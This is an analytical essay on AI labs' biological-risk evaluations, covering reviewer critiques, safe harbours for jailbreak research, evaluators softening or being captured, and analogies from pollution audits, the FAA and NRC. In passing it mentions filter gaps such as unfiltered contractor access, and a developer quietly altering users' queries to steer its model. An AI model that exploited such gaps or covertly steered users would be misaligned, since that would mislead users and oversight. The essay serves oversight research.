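*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) compares what eight AI companies had published about their biological tests. Ho and Berg work at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had already passed expert level on most of the public benchmarks. Ho and Berg found nothing published about biological testing by xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

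Ho and Berg argue that a low score on a test like ProtocolQA is reassuring but a high score is ambiguous, because such tests leave out so much of the real task. ProtocolQA's makers plant errors in public protocols, so a real attacker could look up the correct version. METR, reviewing gpt-oss under OpenAI's terms, advised on how to measure ProtocolQA performance more accurately. Ho and Berg, who were not bound by such terms, could ask whether the test was very useful.

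Ho and Berg had little information about tests that the companies kept private. In the Opus 4 trial, Anthropic had set a fivefold gain over the internet group as the threshold for "significant additional risk". The internet group scored 25%, so the group using the model would have had to score 125% to reach it. That makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic hadn't published the range. Ho and Berg accept that developers should hide some details from attackers, but the range of possible scores would be of little use to an attacker. An employee with the marking scheme could quickly have checked it.

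Ho and Berg conclude that the tests don't provide strong evidence that AI can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still think Anthropic was largely justified in giving Opus 4 stronger protections, because the tests couldn't rule out the danger.

Even a perfect test of ability wouldn't tell a company how much harm to expect. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tries to supply that step for one scenario, in which a lone attacker or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Righetti, who works at the research organisation GovAI, combines six estimates:

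- how many people have a given level of training
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
- what share the authorities or other defences would stop
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

Suppose a randomised trial found that AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that AI could help produce satisfactory attack plans. In Righetti's model, the share of capable graduates then rises from about 1% to 11% and the share who would try doubles, which raises the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. That adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion in damage, which is the level OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines as severe harm.

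Righetti's second figure is very uncertain, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%. The low end is the same as the central estimate without AI help. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower central estimates of 0.1% without AI help and 0.6% with it.

Still, the method lets critics challenge the assumptions behind a threshold, which a bare ratio like Anthropic's 2.8 doesn't. Righetti talked to both Brent and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who disagree mainly about the share of graduates who could do the work. Anyone who thinks 11% is too high can enter a lower number in a public online version of the model and see what changes. The estimates assume no further safeguards, though. To estimate the risk from a particular product, Righetti would need to know how often attackers get past its filters, and the developer holds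 most of that evidence.

### Three chemists and a million tokens

In its Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic accepts part of what Ho and Berg said. It calls its automated tests necessary but not sufficient, and relies heavily on experts who try to plan attacks with the model's help. This reliance on experts raises a different problem, which MCNAIR pointed out in its September 2026 review.

The reviewers accepted Anthropic's conclusion about novel weapons but objected that it depended on the subjective judgements of possibly fewer than ten experts. Three experts rated the model's help with chemical weapons on Anthropic's scale from 0 to 4. Two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, which corresponds to a 3, and the third gave it a 0. The median was 3, but a fourth rating of 0 would have lowered it to 1.5.

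Their other technical objection concerned a test in which participants design RNA sequences with the help of a small dataset. The 57 human participants had up to two to three hours, while the model got two hours of tool use and a million tokens (fragments of text). MCNAIR's reviewers estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times more resources. They priced a million tokens at $50 and the humans' time at $150 to $250 an hour. Those figures alone imply a gap of 6 to 15 times, so their range seems, if anything, cautious.

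Money is a crude measure of effort, since a model can do in minutes what takes a person hours. A better check would be to raise the model's budget and see whether its score improves. The reviewers asked Anthropic to publish the results of such a check, which they couldn't run themselves because the test sequences are secret.

Anthropic's card has a partial answer that the review doesn't discuss. In a separate version of the test, models got 24 hours, two million tokens and, as examples, eight graded attempts by an earlier model. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure. This fits the reviewers' suspicion, but the improvement may have come from the examples rather than the extra budget. The improvement also may not matter much to the conclusion, because Mythos 5.1 already matched the best human participants in the ordinary version, and Anthropic based its case on the model's weak judgement and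 lack of original ideas.

Another result in the card seems more awkward for Anthropic. Five biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the teams included plant disease specialists. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and Anthropic agrees that the generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise. Five teams provide only slim evidence, and the specialists kept a small edge. But the threshold is about replacing scarce experts, and a critic needs only the public card to raise this concern.

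Outsiders did take part in the testing, which qualifies MCNAIR's complaint about the missing outside assessment. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, graded the RNA test, and Frontier Design Group helped run the exercise with the biologists. There is no record that any of them checked whether the results supported Anthropic's verdict.

### What outsiders have to guess

The people who rated Mythos 5.1 mostly used an earlier version without refusals. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were more severe in that version than in the released one, and says this modestly lowers its confidence. An outsider can see that this problem favors Anthropic's conclusion, which depends on those weaknesses, but only someone with access to both versions can find out by how much.

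Reviewers of other system cards have had the same problem. Simula, a Norwegian research centre, notes in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that some headline results depend on internal methods or configurations that the public can't use. It adds that Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI and Google do on some points. Governments and companies also keep key evidence about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks confidential to prevent misuse, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

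Ordinary use of the models has also become less informative. Brent and McKelvey questioned models that predate Anthropic's biological filters. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published when Fable 5 launched in June, explained that the weaker Opus 4.8 would answer queries on some topics instead, so anyone who tested Fable 5 on those topics would have measured Opus 4.8. In August Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85%, but Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that it still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology, which a weapons critic most needs to test. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations pursuing beneficial applications in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2, but a scholar studying how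 much the model would help a terrorist may not qualify.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws a useful distinction between authority over an evaluation's design and control of the resources it runs on, such as computing power, data and access to models. It covers twelve African projects and three joint exercises by government institutes, none of which examined a developer's misuse threat model. Among the African projects, researchers who controlled only the design were at most partially independent, while the two teams that controlled both were highly independent. This link is partly a matter of definition, because the paper counts the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

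Two of the twelve projects worked only from documents, and Adan and colleagues class them as independent only in their critique. MCNAIR's review fits that description well, because its reviewers were free to say that the model's budget was too small but could not increase it.

None of the African projects had access to a model before release, so their evidence came too late to affect the decision to release it. The RAND paper has the same weakness, since it came out at the end of 2025 and covered models from 2024.

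### Account bans and a safe harbour

Researchers who try to break a model's protections may lose their accounts or face legal action. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, says that the leading companies' terms of service prohibited much independent safety research, such as jailbreaking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess threats to national security. In 2023 many companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but the brief calls their follow-up uneven.

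The brief draws on a review of seven developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection. Companies often suspended accounts with little explanation and no formal appeal, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. The threat of suspension can deter researchers, who may need the account for the rest of their work. Some companies protected people who reported security flaws, but this protection covered problems like unauthorised access to accounts and mostly left out safety, according to AI Snake Oil's 2024 post *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

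*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), the paper behind the brief, proposes two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend the researchers' accounts. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea in March 2024.

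A person testing whether a model will help with a weapon types the same things as a person who wants the weapon, so a blanket safe harbour would give attackers a cover story. The paper proposes that companies delegate the authorisation of accounts, so that the developer is not the only judge of who counts as a researcher. That seems workable for research on bias or privacy. For biological weapons, a company would probably keep its filters on for everyone. A safe harbour would then let outsiders attack the filters without fear, but it wouldn't show them what the model can do without filters or reveal a product that runs without them.

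### Whether developers answer

Developers can respond quickly to strong criticism when the fix is easy. Anthropic announced in the system card for Fable 5 that, in a narrow set of cases, it would quietly alter users' queries and steer the model to avoid helping them develop rival frontier models. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the card, Anthropic reversed this within 48 hours of a "massive negative reaction". Users now see when a weaker model takes over. The change concerned honesty towards customers and left the premises about weapons as they were.

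Arguments about weapons are harder to link to any change. Anthropic plans to retire a test of whether models can evade DNA screening because it doubts that the results are very informative about real biology. Ho and Berg made a similar criticism a year earlier, but Anthropic describes the doubt as its own, which may well be true.

MCNAIR's requests have had less visible effect. Later in September Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with a new *System Card* (2026), which again concluded that the model fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, largely because it shared several of Mythos 5.1's weaknesses. The executive summary mentions external testing on automated research but none on chemical or biological weapons. The card came out too soon after the review for this omission to count as a refusal.

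## Why challengers soften their findings

A challenger softens a finding by reporting a known flaw more mildly than the evidence warrants, or by leaving it out. In the worked example, softening would lower the chance that a challenger who has found a flaw reports it plainly. Softening differs from capture, in which the challenger gradually stops seeing the problem as a flaw.

Mild wording can do nearly as much damage as silence, because people given a list of problems tend to deal with the serious ones first. OpenAI adopted most of the recommendations that METR marked as urgent in its gpt-oss review, but few of the others. Some of the others were probably less useful or harder to carry out, so the label may explain only part of the gap. Still, dropping the word "urgent" from a recommendation to seem reasonable would probably have made OpenAI less likely to adopt it.

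A report may be milder because the reviewer saw reassuring evidence, not because the reviewer softened the findings. METR, for example, saw such evidence before it downgraded its objection about Anthropic's training tasks.

### Where the pressure comes from

An evaluator that hopes for repeat business may soften its wording even when, as at OpenAI, no payment depends on the result. This mainly affects contracted evaluators, especially those with few clients. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping around for favourable auditors. Developers usually grant deep access through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees.

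Fear of losing access, a pressure METR has acknowledged, also affects evaluators who take no fee, including government institutes. It may be a stronger pressure than fear of losing a fee, because a charitable foundation can replace the fee, but only the developer can supply its unreleased model.

Publication review lets the developer argue over wording with an evaluator who wants to publish soon. METR disclosed the passage it removed from its gpt-oss review, but evaluators may also leave out a sentence because they expect the company to object, and then there is no cut to disclose. Contracted evaluators face this pressure most often, although employees are even less free to publish.

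Career worries affect employees most, because the developer controls their pay, promotion and references. Government testers who hope to work for a developer later have similar worries. This is one reason Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and audit work in either direction. A professor with a permanent post has little to fear, but a doctoral student in the same department might have more.

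Some challengers soften findings to stay persuasive. Someone who needs managers to act on this finding and the next one may report three problems that the managers will accept and leave out a fourth that might make them doubt the rest. Internal teams probably feel this pressure most because they face the same managers repeatedly. It is the most respectable of the pressures, and sometimes it leads to the right decision, since managers may stop listening to a critic who treats every worry as an emergency. But the fourth problem may be the most important. Managers will accept a complaint about a badly worded survey much more readily than a doubt about whether attackers really need months of help.

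Unaffiliated critics escape most of these pressures, but they have an incentive to exaggerate, because an alarming claim attracts more readers than a measured one.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best causal evidence on softening comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. On paper, auditors needed recertification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

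Regulators, auditors and plants all privately agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

To test a different system, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a package of four changes:

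- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks. These colleges could never audit such plants themselves, so they had no business to win from them.
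- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks, ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent the same colleges to re-check some of these plants too, without warning the auditors.

Under the ordinary system, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under it, where they would attract little attention. The pattern is clearest for particulates, which are soot and dust from the boiler chimney. This table shows the share of particulate readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit:

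| System | Auditors' readings | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants choose and pay the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| All four changes | 39% | 14% |

In the re-checks, 59% of particulate readings at the ordinary plants were over the limit. The auditors had reported only 7%.

The package cut false "compliant" readings by about 80% across all pollutants, to roughly 5% of readings. Some false reporting continued, as the gap between 39% and 14% shows.

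Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported differently depending on which system covered the plant, so the improvement didn't come merely from more honest firms joining the experiment. This is probably the most useful result for thinking about evaluators, because it suggests that choosing people of good character isn't enough.

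Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Almost all of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator punished plants. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was under half the limit. Honest reports therefore gave only the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up.

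### What the experiment can't separate

The Gujarat experiment doesn't by itself establish that evaluators should not take money from the companies they evaluate. Every plant in the reformed group got the whole package of changes, because the sample was too small to test them one at a time. The package changed who paid the auditors and also nearly doubled the typical fee.

Duflo and colleagues doubt that any one change would have worked alone. Without re-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or hand part of it back to the plant in exchange for future favours. With re-checks but no random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still win clients. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples.

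Some evidence hints at the effects of the separate parts, though it doesn't come from random assignment. Reported pollution fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began in the second. Auditors who had recently had a re-check at an ordinary plant also reported more accurately at such plants afterwards. Both hints are about checking auditors' accuracy. Proposals to pay AI evaluators from a common fund would copy only part of what Duflo and colleagues tested if they left out such checks.

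The experiment covers invented readings as well as softened ones. An auditor who reported 140 milligrams of particulates might have measured 200 and softened the finding, or might never have taken a sample. Duflo and colleagues couldn't always tell these cases apart, and the package probably reduced both. An AI evaluator who avoids running a test that might cause trouble is like the auditor who never took a sample.

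According to 3ie (2019), which funded the research, Gujarat's regulator approved random allocation, preset fees and re-checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the gains might shrink over time, for example if the re-checkers began colluding with the auditors.

### Drug trials and credit ratings

Drug companies often pay for trials of their own products. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics that tested the same drugs against each other under different sponsors. For example, the maker of Effexor was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing it with Prozac, and Effexor came out ahead in 12 of them. It came out ahead in only one of the three trials with other funding.

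Across the whole set, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial than when the same drug faced the same rivals without that sponsorship. It was also 73% more likely to be the best drug in the trial. These comparisons are more informative than simple counts because the drugs being compared were the same. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, for instance, results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of trials that industry alone funded and in 80% of those with mixed funding, but companies may fund trials of their more promising drugs. Oostrom found that they do, and that they also choose weaker drugs for comparison.

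Selective publication explained most of the sponsorship effect. Sponsored and unsponsored trials looked similar in length, dosage and the patients they enrolled, but trials in which the manufacturer's drug did well were more likely to be published. When Oostrom added unpublished trials, the effect shrank. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. Other rules and habits changed around the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

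This evidence is more relevant to publication rights than to fees. Each published trial could be honest while the published trials together gave too favorable a picture. The same could happen with AI reviews if developers can veto them or withdraw from a project without public notice. Readers would then need to know which reviews began as well as which were published, and no public list of them currently exists.

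Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and the borrowers often pay them. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. They also cite evidence that, within one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings of complex debt judged it more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, but it concerns expert judgement, so it is closer to the review of a threat model than a chimney reading is.

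### The airport red team

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a small red team after the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103. Its four to eight members made unannounced attempts to get past airport security. Local FAA inspectors had to put a fake bomb in an uncluttered bag, where an X-ray operator could easily see it, but the red team hid the fake bomb among other belongings, as a terrorist might.

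At one European airport, the FAA's red team got 31 out of 31 fake bombs through the checked-baggage system. In *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic*, Dzakovic (2003), a former leader of the team, told the commission investigating the September 2001 attacks that the team breached security up to 90% of the time. He also said that FAA managers had suppressed its warnings. By his account, they ordered the team not to write up some findings or retest the worst airports, and later ordered it to give local offices advance notice of its visits.

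The official record supports only part of this. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002), the internal watchdog of the FAA's parent department, investigated and found no evidence of a cover-up. It found a written report for every mission and concluded that the team had "consistently found and reported" high failure rates. Dzakovic's main example was San Juan airport in Puerto Rico, where he said his manager had told him to leave out an airline manager's remark that staff couldn't do security when it got busy. If so, it was a small but clear case of softening. The FAA manager denied giving that instruction, and a colleague who had been there didn't remember the remark. The team went back to San Juan in each of the next three years.

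Failure rates were slightly higher after the FAA introduced advance notice, which counts against the idea that the policy was a way to produce better scores. But not all team members followed the policy, so the comparison is weak.

The Inspector General did find that FAA headquarters failed to use the red team's reports. Headquarters didn't track whether anyone had fixed the problems. It gave the local offices summaries of the reports, but usually not the letters it sent to airlines demanding corrections. It also didn't tell the red team what its work had led to, so members came to believe it had led to nothing. Some action did follow, including fines and extra training for baggage screeners, but many of the weaknesses remained immediately after the attacks.

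The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003), a federal agency that handles whistleblowers' disclosures, accepted these findings as reasonable after asking the Inspector General further questions. It upheld Dzakovic's central complaint that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the programme and endangered the public, and noted that the damage to security was the same whether managers had hidden the findings or neglected them. Dzakovic thought the Inspector General had ignored his evidence. The Inspector General wasn't an ideal judge of its own department, but the Office of Special Counsel also had Dzakovic's written objections and still didn't find deliberate suppression.

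In the worked example, the red team found the flaws and reported them, and the failure came mostly when someone had to act on the reports. The case is therefore poor evidence that red teams soften their reports, although people often tell it that way, but it does show some of the pressure to do so. After September 2001 the FAA stood the team down, and its successor agency kept all former members out of the new covert testing unit. Dzakovic said he spent most of 2002 punching holes in paper and putting binders together. His complaint of retaliation was still open when the Office of Special Counsel wrote its report. One potential witness backed out of an interview with the Inspector General, citing fear of retaliation. Anyone at the new agency who saw this had a reason to word their next report carefully.

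The FAA also held that it couldn't use the red team's results to fine airlines, because the team's realistic tests went beyond the standard ones that screeners knew about. A team that wanted to see fines would have had to use easier tests. Reviewers of a threat model may face a similar choice, because a company can act more readily on criticism that accepts its framework.

### How far this carries over to AI

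The re-checks in Gujarat worked because pollution is a physical quantity that a second person can measure soon after the first. Much criticism of threat models can't be checked this way. If a reviewer privately thinks it is 50% likely that a novice could succeed after one long conversation, but writes that the possibility "deserves further study", no second team can measure the right answer. Attacks are so rare that a year without one proves little. Experts also disagree, and Ziosi and colleagues note a lack of stable scientific consensus about risk management for the most capable AI systems, so a softened report can easily pass for an honest difference of opinion.

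An evaluator who softens findings runs little risk of exposure, and a developer that wants candour can't easily reward it. Paying reviewers for accuracy, as the researchers did in Gujarat, would require someone to know the accurate answer.

Softening is easiest to catch in findings about how much help the model gives and which routes the safeguards cover, because a second evaluator can rerun a capability test, regrade a sample of plans from a trial, or count the requests that reached a model without passing through its filters. Softened judgements about attackers and about where the threshold belongs are the hardest to catch.

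Concern for their reputation may discourage AI evaluators from softening their findings more than it discouraged Gujarat's auditors. The auditors wrote for a regulator that barely read their reports, and their clients wanted a cheap document. An AI developer invites a well-known evaluator partly for its reputation, which is less useful to the developer if people think the evaluator goes easy on clients. METR's public criticism of Anthropic's argument about automated research fits this view, as does its willingness to publish its own compromises.

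Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation gives better incentives in markets with only a few auditors, and they found some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. But they also note that very concentrated markets in the United States failed to keep reporting reliable without oversight. Softening a finding damages an evaluator's reputation only if people discover it, which is less likely with a threat model than with a company's accounts, where an eventual bankruptcy may expose the problem. So the more likely danger in AI is probably a careful evaluator who picks the milder of two defensible phrases, rather than one who invents results.

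No published study appears to measure how often AI evaluators soften their findings. The 80% and 49% figures show that the pressures can be strong elsewhere, but they aren't estimates for AI.

### Telling the decision-makers in private

Softening a finding in public may do less harm if the people who can fix the problem get the full version. A reviewer may be blunter in a private memo, which can't embarrass the company, and publishing some details would help attackers. Anthropic, for example, didn't know that its contractor platforms ran without filters, and a confidential note would have been enough to tell it.

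Most of the pressures to soften findings also apply to private reports. An evaluator who hopes for another contract, or an employee who hopes for promotion, has as much reason to soften criticism in a memo to the company as in public. The exception is publication review, which mainly concerns what outsiders will read.

The full version may also reach people who have little reason to act on it. Managers of the dirtiest plants in Gujarat could have measured their own pollution at any time, and presumably some had a good idea of it, but they cleaned up when the regulator was about to get accurate readings. FAA headquarters received the red team's written reports for years without making lasting improvements. Publicity isn't a sure remedy either, since the Inspector General had also reported on weaknesses in airport security for several years before the attacks.

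Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a summary or redacted version while the full report goes to the company's executives and board, and sometimes to regulators. This is better than a private note to the team that wrote the threat model, because a board or regulator can overrule that team. It still leaves out others who rely on the threat model to make decisions, such as a hospital choosing an AI supplier or a rival company that has borrowed the same assumption about novices.

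Reviewers can avoid much of the conflict by withholding dangerous details while reporting how serious the problem is. A reviewer could leave out the name of an unfiltered tool and still write that such a tool exists, that the threat model omits it, and that the company's risk rating is too low as a result.

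## How red teams come to share the assumptions they should test

Capture happens when a challenger comes to share the assumptions or interests of the body it should challenge, until it no longer sees that body's flaws. A reviewer who softens a report sees the flaws but plays them down. Capture is harder to deal with, because most remedies for softening are meant for reviewers who are holding something back. A captured reviewer would write the same report even if a neutral fund paid them and they could publish anything.

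If the outsider in the worked example were gradually captured, picking up the insider's habits of thought, their chance of looking for the weak assumption would fall from 0.7 to 0.2. The chance of getting it corrected would then fall from 0.21 to 0.06, even if the outsider remained as honest and as free to publish as before.

### Routes to capture

Some red teams share the developer's assumptions from the start because whoever sets them up picks people who are easy to work with. A manager staffing an internal team knows which colleagues make meetings difficult, and a developer choosing an evaluator can read the candidates' earlier reviews. This can happen even if nobody wants an uncritical team, because agreeable people may be skilled and honest and still see less to object to.

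Other reviewers come to share a company's assumptions through long service. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, so someone who reviewed the reports for two years would read between four and eight. A reviewer who accepted in the first report that attackers need months of help would find it awkward to object in the fifth. By then they would also have heard the company's explanations for its odd choices. Many of those explanations are probably right, which makes the wrong ones harder to notice.

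Reviewers can also absorb a developer's view through its vocabulary and data. Someone who asks how many universal jailbreaks exist has partly accepted that only universal ones matter, though an attacker stuck on a single step might need much less. Anthropic's filters logged nothing from its contractor platforms, so even a suspicious reviewer who relied on the logs would have missed the same activity as the company.

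Staff who move between a developer and a red team take their assumptions with them. A former employee of the developer knows where to look for problems but may also assume that certain questions were settled years ago.

Finally, some challengers review work that they helped to produce. This is probably the most important route for biological threat models.

### Reviewing one's own tests

Developers rely on outside biosecurity organisations to build many of the tests behind their threat assessments. Mueller and Donoughe report that model cards or risk frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have cited SecureBio's tests. SecureBio also licenses tests to several developers, measures how human experts score on them, and checks the quality of other tests.

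SecureBio has also worked on safeguards, giving developers lists of dangerous biological topics and datasets for filtering training data. It says these directly influenced the design of several leading models. It broadly assesses models before release and has reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports.

The same organization can design tests of a model and review a report that relies on them. Anthropic's risk reports draw heavily on its system cards to describe what its models can do, and the system cards draw on tests like SecureBio's. An assessor from SecureBio who reviews such a report is therefore partly judging evidence from tests that colleagues designed.

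An assessor who helped build a test is well placed to notice that a developer ran it badly or misread a score, but is less likely to ask whether the test belongs in the developer's argument. Ho and Berg, who had no part in building ProtocolQA, could ask whether a high score on it meant much. If a test's makers asked the same question, they might have to admit that a year's work had measured the wrong thing.

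The usual reply is that few other people have the expertise, and there is a lot of truth in this. Writing a good virology test takes virologists who also understand AI models, and the people who write one usually know its weaknesses best. SecureBio also acknowledges the main weakness. Mueller and Donoughe call it an open question how scores on such tests translate into real-world risk, and they make answering it a priority for 2026.

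But judging whether a test supports a conclusion takes less specialised skill than building the test. A microbiologist who has never designed a benchmark could say whether a test's questions resemble the problems that stop novices in a laboratory. A developer could keep SecureBio as a reviewer of the whole report and ask someone else to review the parts that rest on SecureBio's tests. That is harder for tests that SecureBio keeps private, such as its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, because the second reviewer would need permission to see the questions.

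The shortage of experts also affects government testers. SecureBio has a contract with CAISI for biological research and development, and is taking part in another to supply biological tests to the European Union's AI Office. If its tests rely on the same mistaken assumption about what novices find difficult, a developer and two governments could all get the same wrong answer and take their agreement as confirmation.

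### The mock attackers at nuclear plants

American regulators faced a similar argument about scarce expertise in 2004, when a company that guarded nuclear power plants won the contract to stage mock attacks on them.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests plants with mock commando raids, in which a team of attackers tries to reach equipment whose destruction could release radiation and the plant's guards try to stop them. The attackers work within the "design basis threat", the NRC's description of how many attackers a plant must be able to defeat, and with what training, weapons and tactics. Like a misuse threat model, it describes an adversary and so determines how much protection is enough.

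Before September 2001, the mock attackers were police officers or guards, sometimes from the very plant under test. In trial exercises afterwards, NRC staff saw that some teams didn't attack as well as a credible enemy would, and they began to plan a better force. *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006), by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, reports that industry representatives worried a single permanent team would become too good and exceed the design basis threat. The staff favoured a team of industry personnel who would return to their plants after two or three years and train the guards there. The reason was sensible, but the plan meant that people would routinely move between attacking plants and helping to defend them.

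In June 2003, the Department of Energy, which has its own nuclear sites, offered to supply trained attackers. The NRC's staff left the offer out of the options paper they sent to the commissioners. The chairman later said staff who knew of such an offer should have told him. The department would probably have used a subsidiary of the security company Wackenhut that guarded no power plants.

The commissioners left the job to the industry. In June 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the plants' owners, hired Wackenhut, which guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants. POGO, a watchdog group, told the NRC's chairman that this was a "blatant conflict of interest".

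In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Wells (2004), a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also told a House subcommittee that the relationship raised questions about the attackers' independence. Wells described a June 2003 exercise at Oak Ridge, an Energy Department site in Tennessee, where guards working for the company had scored unusually well. The department's inspector general found indications that they might have cheated, perhaps in many tests going back to the mid-1980s. The allegations included studying the attack plans beforehand and disabling the sensors that recorded when a guard had been shot.

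The NRC (2004) replied that Wackenhut's familiarity with plant designs should make it a "more worthy and knowledgeable" adversary. It added that the industry had committed to three safeguards. The attack team's manager would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive, the team would include guards from sites protected by rival companies, and nobody would attack their own plant. The NRC would judge the results itself.

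Two years later, the NRC Office of the Inspector General called these steps reasonable and saw no irregularities in the exercises it observed at three plants. One commissioner pointed out that the old system, in which a plant's own guards could play the attackers, had been worse. But the commitments were voluntary, and the NRC had no power to enforce them. The Inspector General's office couldn't rule out that Wackenhut's attackers and guards exchanged details of the raids. In March 2006, the executive responsible for keeping the two groups apart moved to an operations job within the company.

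The raids did find flaws. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) describes one site where some or all of the attackers got into the protected area in each of three raids. The owner told GAO it spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months. GAO doesn't say who guarded the site, so we can't tell from this case whether Wackenhut went easy on its own guards.

The attackers had to stay within the number of people, weapons, explosives and tactics in the design basis threat. They could therefore show that a plant couldn't defend against the threat the NRC had described, but not that the NRC's description was wrong.

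That makes the way the NRC wrote the description more important, and the signs of capture are stronger there. The NRC has its own threat analysts, who study intelligence about terrorists. In early 2003 they asked the industry to comment on a draft of the new design basis threat. The industry objected to including certain weapons, in some cases because defending against them would cost too much. The analysts then dropped some of those weapons from their recommendations and decided against including a larger vehicle bomb.

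NRC officials said the analysts had made these changes after looking again at the intelligence and at what defences were reasonable. GAO found that the intelligence hadn't changed. The commissioners then removed two more weapons and gave no reason in the memorandum recording their decision. GAO accepted that commissioners may consider what a private guard force can reasonably do, but wanted them to set out criteria for that judgement. It also wanted a different office to deal with the industry so that the analysts could concentrate on the threat. The NRC said it had combined the threat analysis with industry consultation only to save time after the September 11 attacks, and had since gone back to doing the analysis first.

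The public record can't show whether the analysts were captured. Good arguments may have persuaded them, or they may have given in while privately thinking that the weapons belonged on the list. GAO wrote that the process created the appearance of industry influence. It also saw a possibility that the industry had inappropriately influenced how the analysts read the intelligence, but it didn't conclude that it had.

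AI developers could easily make the same mistake. Product managers may tell the people writing a threat model that stricter filters would drive away thousands of legitimate biologists. That is a good reason to set the threshold carefully, but it isn't evidence of how skilled attackers are or how much help they need.

### What happens when insiders are told to disagree

An obvious defence against capture is to order some employees to disagree. Psychologists have studied a version of this, the devil's advocate, who argues against a group's preferred choice regardless of their own opinion.

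Research suggests that having a devil's advocate is better than having no critic at all. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who weren't. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies of devil's advocates and similar methods, and found that the experiments favoured devil's advocates, though the groups in them were mostly students. Roberto (2012) and colleagues had groups solve a mystery, and groups with an assigned devil's advocate did much better than groups without one.

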